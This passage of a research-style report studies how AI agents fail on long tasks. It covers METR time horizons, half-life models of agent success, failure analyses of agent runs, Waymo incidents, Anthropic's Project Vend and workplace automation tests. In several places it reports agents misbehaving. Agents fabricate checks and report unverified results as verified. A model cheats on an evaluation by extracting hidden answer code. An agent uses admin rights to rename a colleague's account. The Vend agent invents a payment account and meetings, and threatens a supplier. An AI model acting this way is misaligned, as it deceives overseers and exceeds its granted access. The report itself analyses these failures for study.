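If every round trip preserved the same share of the content, we could predict the result after all ten trips from the result after the first. The third column below gives that prediction for five of the models.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 | Measured after 20 |
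|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

Damage accumulated, but all five models lost less than a constant rate would predict. The averages are therefore not evidence that early errors made later ones more likely, although Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. One possible reason for the smaller loss is that some documents are much easier to damage than others and lose most of their content early. Another is that most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so some edits came up twice, and whatever a model tends to lose in a particular edit may already be gone the second time.

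The table also shows why a short test is not enough. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 percentage points apart after 20.

The loss depended heavily on the kind of document. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports a loss of 19–34% over 20 edits for strong models, which matches the range of the five best models in the paper. For Python code, the loss was under 1% on average, and Python was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the content.

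The same note warns against reading too much into these figures. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and points out that commercial systems add verification and specialised tools. The paper tested only a basic harness, which let models edit files and run code, and four models scored an average of six percentage points lower with it than without it. The note also says that the measure of damage does not cover task completion or user satisfaction.

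These are reasonable qualifications, since few people would order 20 edits in a row without opening the file. But the method can also miss errors. If the model puts a taxi fare under "food" when it splits the ledger, merging the files may still restore the original perfectly. The basic risk does not depend on the exact figures. If the shop's agent drops a digit from the dairy's phone number while tidying the supplier list, every later version of the list will have the wrong number until somebody checks it against another source.

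### Where the error enters

Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that a single result, such as pass or fail, becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers increasingly study whole runs instead. Reading a whole run can show how an agent failed and what it left changed. In one run, an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", which it could do because it was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and then waited for the real Turner to reply. Its task was also to copy the code and start a server, but by the end it had copied nothing, and the account still had the wrong name.

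A label such as "stopped making progress" would describe the 81 turns of waiting, but Wang, Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the agent's earlier decision to rename an account instead of looking Turner up. The agent then continued on the false assumption that it had asked Turner. Two observations during the run contained evidence of what had happened, but the agent never acted on them.

They then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, look for the same elements in 95 other failed runs. Of these, 88 came from a public collection of failures by two systems in which several agents share the work, mostly on questions that require research. For each run, the model recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against it, and any attempt to correct it.

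In the 88 runs, the fault occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median delay before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored an observation.

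Faults early in a long run don't show that agents are most error-prone at the start, because an agent that gets stuck lengthens the run. The longer the run, the earlier the original fault falls as a share of it. In the Alex Turner run, both harmful actions came within the first 17 of 98 actions, or about the first sixth. If the harness had stopped the agent after ten turns of waiting, the same actions would have fallen within the first 63% of the run.

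Looking for the earliest fault also affects which step is chosen. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in the collection's runs, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model chose the same step in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, this was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that led to the decisive mistake.

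### Evidence that the agents did not use

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 41 of those runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. Together, these make up 88% of the 68 runs. In one of the 19, an agent assigned to check some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

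In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that still contained the false belief and soon got stuck again.

These numbers come only from failed runs, so they can't show that agents almost never use contrary evidence. Suppose agents see contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, correct themselves in 900 and succeed, and ignore the evidence in the other 100 and fail. Someone who read only the failures would find that agents had ignored the evidence every time. It is also unsurprising that no response fully removed the error, since a run with a successful repair would usually not have failed. The findings do show that many failures were avoidable with information the system already had. Estimating how often agents recover would require reading successful runs as well.

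Many engineers rely on checkpoints, which let a system return to an earlier state. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so they expect the agent to repeat it. They did not test these judgements, and a language model can choose differently the second time, so some of the 56 runs might have succeeded. In other cases, restoring the agent is not enough even if it then chooses well. In the Alex Turner run, for example, restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

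By the same kind of judgement, an independent checker that read the evidence the agents ignored could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Nobody has yet tested this by rerunning the agents with such a checker.

The annotation is uncertain because no person annotated the same runs by the same rules. A text search through the whole collection, which doesn't depend on the annotation, found that 26 of 58 runs by one system ended when a content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. Anyone who used their labels to improve the agents would have been trying to fix the wrong part of the system.

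### Right answers that agents destroyed

An agent can also fail after finding the right code to change. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 runs in which agents tried to repair software with the programmers' own repairs. With two of the three harnesses, the five more capable models had found and edited the right functions in 60–69% of their failed runs.

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at 914 failures of this kind, all from one harness and one set of problems. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code but then abandoned or overwrote its own progress, a pattern they call coherence collapse. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of the edits survived. In the other 97, it wrote something close to the correct repair and later spoiled it.

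Five of those 97 agents had produced exactly the programmers' repair and then discarded it. When the researchers submitted the discarded versions, all five passed the tests. These agents would therefore have succeeded if the harness had saved each version that passed the available tests and kept the agent from overwriting it. A checkpoint works well in these cases because the tests can identify a good state to return to.

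However, even counting another 25 runs in which the discarded repair was nearly identical to the correct one, saving versions could have prevented at most 30 of the 914 failures, or about 3%. In the much larger group of runs with repeated edits, there may have been no good version to save.

### What changes as tasks get longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthened tasks and recorded more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on longer tasks in all four settings. With operating systems and databases, success rates fell slowly at first, then sharply. On websites they dropped sharply once tasks were slightly longer, and with robots they fell steeply from the start.

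If each added part had the same chance of causing failure, success would fall by the same proportion each time, for example from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%. The largest drop in percentage points would come first. The results for robots could fit this pattern. With operating systems and databases, success declined slowly and then dropped sharply, so the later additions must have been riskier than the earlier ones. This could be because errors compounded or because the later additions were harder.

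As tasks got longer, planning mistakes and memory failures became the dominant kinds of failure. Some memory failures occurred even though the information was still in the agent's context. For example, a shopping agent filtered for new products but later put a refurbished one in the basket. Constraint pinning would not have helped in this case, because the agent still had the requirement in context.

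A language model sorted the failures into seven types. On 40 sample runs, its agreement with a human expert was 0.84 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other, so the types are open to interpretation. They also describe symptoms better than causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a different set of labels and found "incorrect verification" in 44 of their 95 runs. The original faults in those 44 runs included wrong decisions, invented facts, garbled handovers, misread observations and defective instructions.

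In the software repairs, coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter. Almost all of this increase came from runs with repeated failed edits. Part of the increase follows from the definition, because a run needs at least three edits to count and short runs have less room for them. Struggling agents also tend to produce long runs. Agents spoiled nearly correct repairs about equally often in short and long runs, which suggests that a growing context was not the cause.

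In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue more strongly that length itself is the problem. Their agents have to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one task, an agent moves around a grid and works out what five letters do to its score and energy. In another, it works out how a machine transforms sequences of letters. In the third, it breeds alien organisms with three copies of every gene. Standard runs take more than 60 tool calls, and the heaviest take more than 400.

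People did much better than all five models, which were from 2024 and 2025, so the tasks are not impossibly hard. Luo and colleagues again report much higher human scores in the version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

To separate length from difficulty, they varied the number of hidden rules in the grid. The score of GLM-4.5, an open Chinese model, fell from 34.4% with one rule to 14.1% with two and 5.6% with five. But these scores are shares of the points available, and more rules mean more points. Converted back, the agent earned the equivalent of 0.34 rules when there was one to find and 0.28 when there were two to five. It found hardly less in the longer tasks, so the problem seems to be more that it seldom discovers even one rule than that its reasoning breaks down over time.

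Extra steps didn't reliably help either. On the grid, GLM-4.5 did best with a limit of 125 steps and slightly worse with 150. In the breeding task, it did best with 25. Agents made better use of long runs after a simple change to the harness. When the context was nearly full, the harness cleared everything except the basic instructions and prompted the agent to reread its notes.

Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to agents that hold on to their early assumptions. They note that GLM-4.5's word choice became more predictable as a run went on. This could happen because the agent was stuck, but also because it had learned something and was justifiably more certain. Some agents instead stopped too soon. When DeepSeek-V3 could choose when to stop, it cut its tool calls in the breeding task from about 71 to 12. Its score rose slightly, so it had apparently learned little from the extra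 experiments.

### Do errors come in clusters?

The simplest model of a long run assumes that errors occur independently. Song and Cai (2027) tested this in the conference paper *World Model Science* by comparing the true state of a task at each step with the state implied by the agent's record. In simulated customer service for a shop, errors came in longer bursts than independent errors would at the same average rate. A two-state model, in which the chance of an error depends on whether the previous step had one, fit the data better. This model is similar to the chain described earlier, in which an agent slips off course and later returns.

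Such bursts can occur in at least two ways without any error making a new one more likely. First, a false belief can last. An agent that wrongly thinks it has refunded a customer is wrong at every step until it finds out otherwise, and the measure counts each of those steps. Second, some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 9%, with independent errors within each task. The overall rate is 5%, but the chance of an error right after another is 8.2%, because a task that has just produced an error is probably one of the hard ones.

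Agents in ALFWorld, the simulated household, quickly abandoned false beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Agents in Vending-Bench could hold a false belief for months of simulated time. One likely reason for the difference is that a household agent that looks for a cup in the wrong cupboard immediately sees that it isn't there, while a vending agent that has stopped reading its email can miss evidence that its belief is false.

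Early signs of trouble were also a poor guide to later failure. In an artificial puzzle, the amount of pressure Song and Cai added almost perfectly separated runs that collapsed from runs that didn't. In the customer-service task, where trouble arose naturally, they compared runs that later failed with runs that succeeded. The failed run had shown more signs of trouble in only about 62% of comparisons, and guessing would give 50%. Task difficulty predicted failure about as well. A monitor that relied on such signs would miss many failures and raise many false alarms.

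Song and Cai borrow ideas from a theory in physics in which small disturbances can set off avalanches of any size. But bounded distributions fit the bursts in the customer-service task better than the unbounded one that the pure form of the theory predicts, and Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support a universal critical point.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be over long tasks. The records suggest that independent errors at a constant rate are a useful baseline for comparing real runs, but not a law. Real runs depart from it in different directions. Documents lost less over 20 edits than expected from the first two, success with operating systems and databases fell more abruptly than a constant rate allows, and customer-service errors came in bursts. No single correction to p^T would fit all three, so an error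 rate measured in short runs isn't a safe guide to long runs of the same task.

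## Success rates by length of task

METR gives agents tasks of many lengths and records how often they succeed, because error rates from short runs predict long runs poorly. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that how long a task takes human experts strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

METR computes an agent's time horizon in four steps:

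1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly relies on estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task about six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. Software scores every run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating.
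3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. In a note of March 2026, METR gives a formula that amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h the agent's 50% horizon and β a number that sets how quickly success declines. The 80% horizon is then h · (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour ones.

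METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many uses would call for one. Estimating it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If two in every hundred short tasks are scored wrongly, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%.

### From an hour to a work week

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The choice of tasks affected the estimates a good deal, as GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes though the model had not changed.

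By February 2026, the new tasks were also nearly too easy to measure the best agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Only 31 of the tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. In May 2026, METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

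METR (2026) found that the horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and counted attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the two recent figures from January. A change of tasks alone can move the doubling time by this much, so the comparison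 shows neither a slowdown nor a speed-up.

The work-week figure is rough because most of the human times behind it are estimates. When METR checked earlier estimates against measured times, it concluded that 80% of them were within a factor of four of the true value. A task estimated at 40 hours might take people 10 hours, or 160. These errors partly cancel out over many tasks, unless the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

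In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how errors shared across all the human task times would affect agents' time horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon would become 92 or 17 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because multiplying all human times by the same number multiplies every agent's horizon by that number and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

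### Tasks that need judgment

Models did worse on the new tasks that no program can score. In one, they designed tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

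A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer immediately, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, for example when choosing a new research direction. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to estimate a trend.

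### A half-life for agents

METR's curve describes how success declines with length without explaining why it does. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. This is the p^T model with human minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon H is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of success on a task of human length t is

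S(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon H, or 0.32 H. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of H, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

If the model is right and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would reach any given task length about six months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon would reach it about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. Ord also took the model's fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

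A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits the prediction less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first estimates for it, which were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The predicted 80% horizon was 44 minutes.

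### Is it the agent or the curve?

The gap could come from the way METR fits the data. Its curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even those. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

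Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A much smaller correction would make GPT-5's horizons match the half-life model. Lowering its 50% horizon by 20% and raising its 80% horizon by 40% gives 110 and 35 minutes, a ratio of 0.32.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR tried to correct for them by adding more random error to the times, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero error. It did this for Opus 4.6 with four kinds of curve, on all tasks and on private tasks only. The ratio calculated from the corrected horizons is between 0.17 and 0.23 in all eight cases. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but none of these results supports a ratio of 0.32.

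*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides stronger evidence against a single constant hazard. It reanalyses METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a half-life of five minutes would pass 76% of two-minute tasks and under 2% of thirty-minute tasks.

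Increasing a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes also lies in this flat part of the curve, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of public tasks in AI research. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

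### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Suppose the gap is real. One explanation is that the hazard falls as a task goes on. An agent may be most likely to fail early, while it is still working out what the task requires, and become safer once it has a sound plan. A standard formula for this, the Weibull curve, adds one number to the half-life model:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes and 80% horizon of 25 minutes give a k of about 2/3, so the hazard halves whenever the time gets eight times as long, as from the tenth minute to the eightieth. The table shows three curves' predictions for GPT-5. All three match its 50% horizon, and the last two also match its 80% horizon.

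| Human time | Constant hazard | Falling hazard | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |

The last two columns are close together, and METR found that both types of curve predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well.

Ord notes that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard never falls during any single task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest. It would pass 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. The hazard would appear to fall from 27% in the first hour to about 6% per hour between the fourth and the eighth because the agent would already have failed nearly all the hard tasks, leaving almost only easy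 ones.

Repeated runs of the same task can help to tell these explanations apart. If success depended only on how long a task takes humans, GPT-5 would have roughly a 50% chance on every task close to its horizon, and all six runs would have the same outcome on only about 5% of such tasks or fewer. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A mixture can explain why the outcome was the same in every run for about two thirds of the tasks, but a falling hazard common to all tasks can't.

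The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of all combinations of model and task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would already be about 60% if runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right odds, because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model.

This doesn't rule out that the hazard also falls within each task. Length may have little to do with why GPT-5 never solves some of the tasks. If a task needs a skill the agent lacks, the agent would fail a ten-minute version as well.

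With this mixture, the agent's overall success rate is 50%, but its chance on a second attempt at a task depends on how the first went. If the agent solves the middle third of tasks half the time, a second attempt after a failure has about a 17% chance of success, because most failures come from tasks the agent never solves. After a success, the chance is about 83%. If Tuesday's work is as similar to Monday's as a second attempt is to the first, the agent gets through both days about 42% of the time, not 25%.

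### Where in a run the agent fails

The success rates at one hour and at eight hours come from different tasks, and each run counts only as a pass or a fail, so none of these curves shows when a run goes wrong.

Two agents can have the same eight-hour half-life but fail at different times. The first has an 8.3% chance of failing in each hour of work. The second chooses a plan in the first few minutes, and always finishes if the plan is workable but fails if it is hopeless. Longer tasks are harder to plan, so its success rate declines with length exactly as the first agent's does. If neither has gone wrong after seven hours of an eight-hour task, the first agent still has an 8.3% chance of failing and the second has none. METR's curve would be identical for both, so somebody deciding whether to check the work in the last hour would also need to know which agent they had.

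The annotated failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues collected locate the original fault in each run, but calculating a hazard rate would also require data from successful runs. A more direct experiment would start some agents from correct, half-finished work and compare their success on the second half with that of agents that had done the first half themselves. If the agents given correct work did better, that would suggest that earlier mistakes, rather than the difficulty of the later steps, cause the drop in success.

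### Comparing agents with people

People fail at long tasks too. Ord reports that in METR's original data, the people METR hired succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. An agent that succeeds at a quarter of 12-hour tasks looks unreliable on METR's curve but may be about as reliable as those people. This is a good reason to compare agents with people at each task length instead of assuming that people always succeed.

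The human curve declines much more slowly than it would under a constant hazard, which would reduce a 50% success rate at an hour and a half to 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which understates how far the human curve departs from a constant hazard.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But he also points out that pooling people of different ability would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard. Pooling tasks of different difficulty creates the same ambiguity.

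Human failures also affect the horizons. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so it leaves out a person who gives up after six hours, even though that person would have needed more than six hours to finish. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. The size of this correction is uncertain, because stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks.

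Human reliability also varies. METR asks people to work as quickly as possible on projects they have never seen, and likens them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knows the code might finish sooner and fail less often, so an agent that matches METR's contractors at every task length could still be a poor replacement for the person who does the job now.

### Long tasks in a stable world

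These results provide some evidence about self-induced shift. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems and a bad repair can create more. An agent would struggle to finish a week of such work without noticing and undoing many mistakes. Agents whose horizons have grown from an hour to a work week must make fewer serious errors or recover from more of them, though we can't tell from the success rates how much each contributes.

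These success rates are much weaker evidence about external shift, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified. Ord adds that the original tasks involved no other agents and had generous limits on resources. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the work was judged as a whole instead of scored automatically. Faisal reports much shorter time horizons for the work that AI companies' employees give their models.

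Measuring a second time horizon on tasks that change partway through would fill part of this gap. METR could rename a database column or replace one requirement with another halfway through a run, and see how much this changes the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time. The people whose completion times define task length would have to face the same change, since it would slow them down too.

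## Agents at work outside the laboratory

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco while Alphabet's Waymo driverless taxis were carrying passengers. The cut affected 130,000 customers at one point. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. This change in conditions was unplanned and affected the whole fleet in the area at once.

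### Dark traffic lights and a closed freeway

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars had a rule to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car would sometimes request confirmation before going ahead. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo doesn't say how many cars waited, or for how long.

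Suppose 20 people answer requests from cars, and each answer takes a minute. They can easily keep up with eight requests a minute. If 300 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes for an answer, probably while stopped in a junction.

Each car's request for confirmation may have been sensible on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. The simple rule given earlier for how often to check assumes that a check always takes the same time, but here checks took longer as more cars requested them. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote helpers may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat every car as independent.

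Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This improves what this report calls inference quality, because a car with information that the whole district has lost power has less reason to send a query about each light.

In November 2026 several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This was the opposite of the mistake in the power cut, when cars stopped although they should have gone. Making the cars generally bolder or more cautious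 would therefore help with one problem but risk worsening the other.

Fortune's article also reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars could still be dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 18, and that one mile in 10,000 falls in a rare condition that makes the cars 100 times as dangerous as a human driver normally is. Those miles would account for only one of the 18 crashes. Solving the problem would improve the figure from 82% to 83%, so someone watching only the average would hardly notice the problem or its solution.

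The average also counts only injury crashes. The period Waymo analysed includes the power cut, but a taxi that blocks a junction for 15 minutes isn't counted, even if it holds up an ambulance. Cars that run the same software can also all make the same mistake on the same evening, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. A city might reasonably accept the 82% as good evidence that the cars prevent injuries and still want to know how the fleet will behave in the next blackout.

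### A shop with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the simulated vending business described earlier, let Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the office's messaging system. Staff at Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

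The agent was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Its biggest loss came from buying many of these cubes and pricing them below what it had paid.

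Unlike the simulated customers, Anthropic's employees argued with the agent. They persuaded it to issue discount codes, and others then used those codes to get their own prices reduced, so each concession changed the conditions for the agent's next sale. A simulator with passive customers can't produce this kind of self-induced shift. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

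The strangest episode began on 31 March 2025, when the agent reported a conversation with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. After a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another firm to restock the shop and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realized it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting that never happened, in which the security team said someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. After telling employees this story, it went back to running the shop.

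Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this or how the agent recovered. The agent did recover by the definition used here, but through another false belief, which remained in its notes. Anyone who judged recovery only by the agent's later behaviour would have missed that belief.

Anthropic names a newer model as one major change in the second phase of *Project Vend*, and a summary of that phase lists many others. The agent moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and got a system for tracking customers and a better view of its stock. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive, a third designed merchandise, and the business grew to three sites. Sourcing, pricing and finances improved, although one progress note shows sales of $2,649 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. One can't tell whether that was bad without knowing how much of the quarter was left.

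IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model, instructions, tools and roles were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. An owner who wants to copy the improvement would have to copy everything. Running the old model with the new tools for a month would have helped separate their effects, but the customers would have changed between the two months, since by then they had practice at getting discounts.

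### Work inside organisations

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tried to automate its own work. In November 2026 it tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks its employees do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

An October round with slightly older models illustrates that standard. It covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They regard this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. This matches the simple model of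 a long task, in which an agent can fail despite getting most parts right.

One of the errors is especially relevant to long tasks. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Like the shop's agent that took half-price milk sales for ordinary demand, it accidentally distorted its own data and then treated the result as a fact about the world.

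Epoch's scores may slightly understate progress, because models will keep falling short on a test that drops tasks once they can do them. Hong and colleagues removed a task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out and that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, reports that the median project took humans 11.5 hours and that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 4.17% of projects. METR had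 estimated that model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. That implies it would succeed on about half of METR's tasks that are as long as a typical freelance project, but it succeeded on only about one in 24 of the freelance projects.

OpenAI has the most detailed published figures on agents' work inside a company. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same document reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives success rates without any intervention from the company's November report:

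| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

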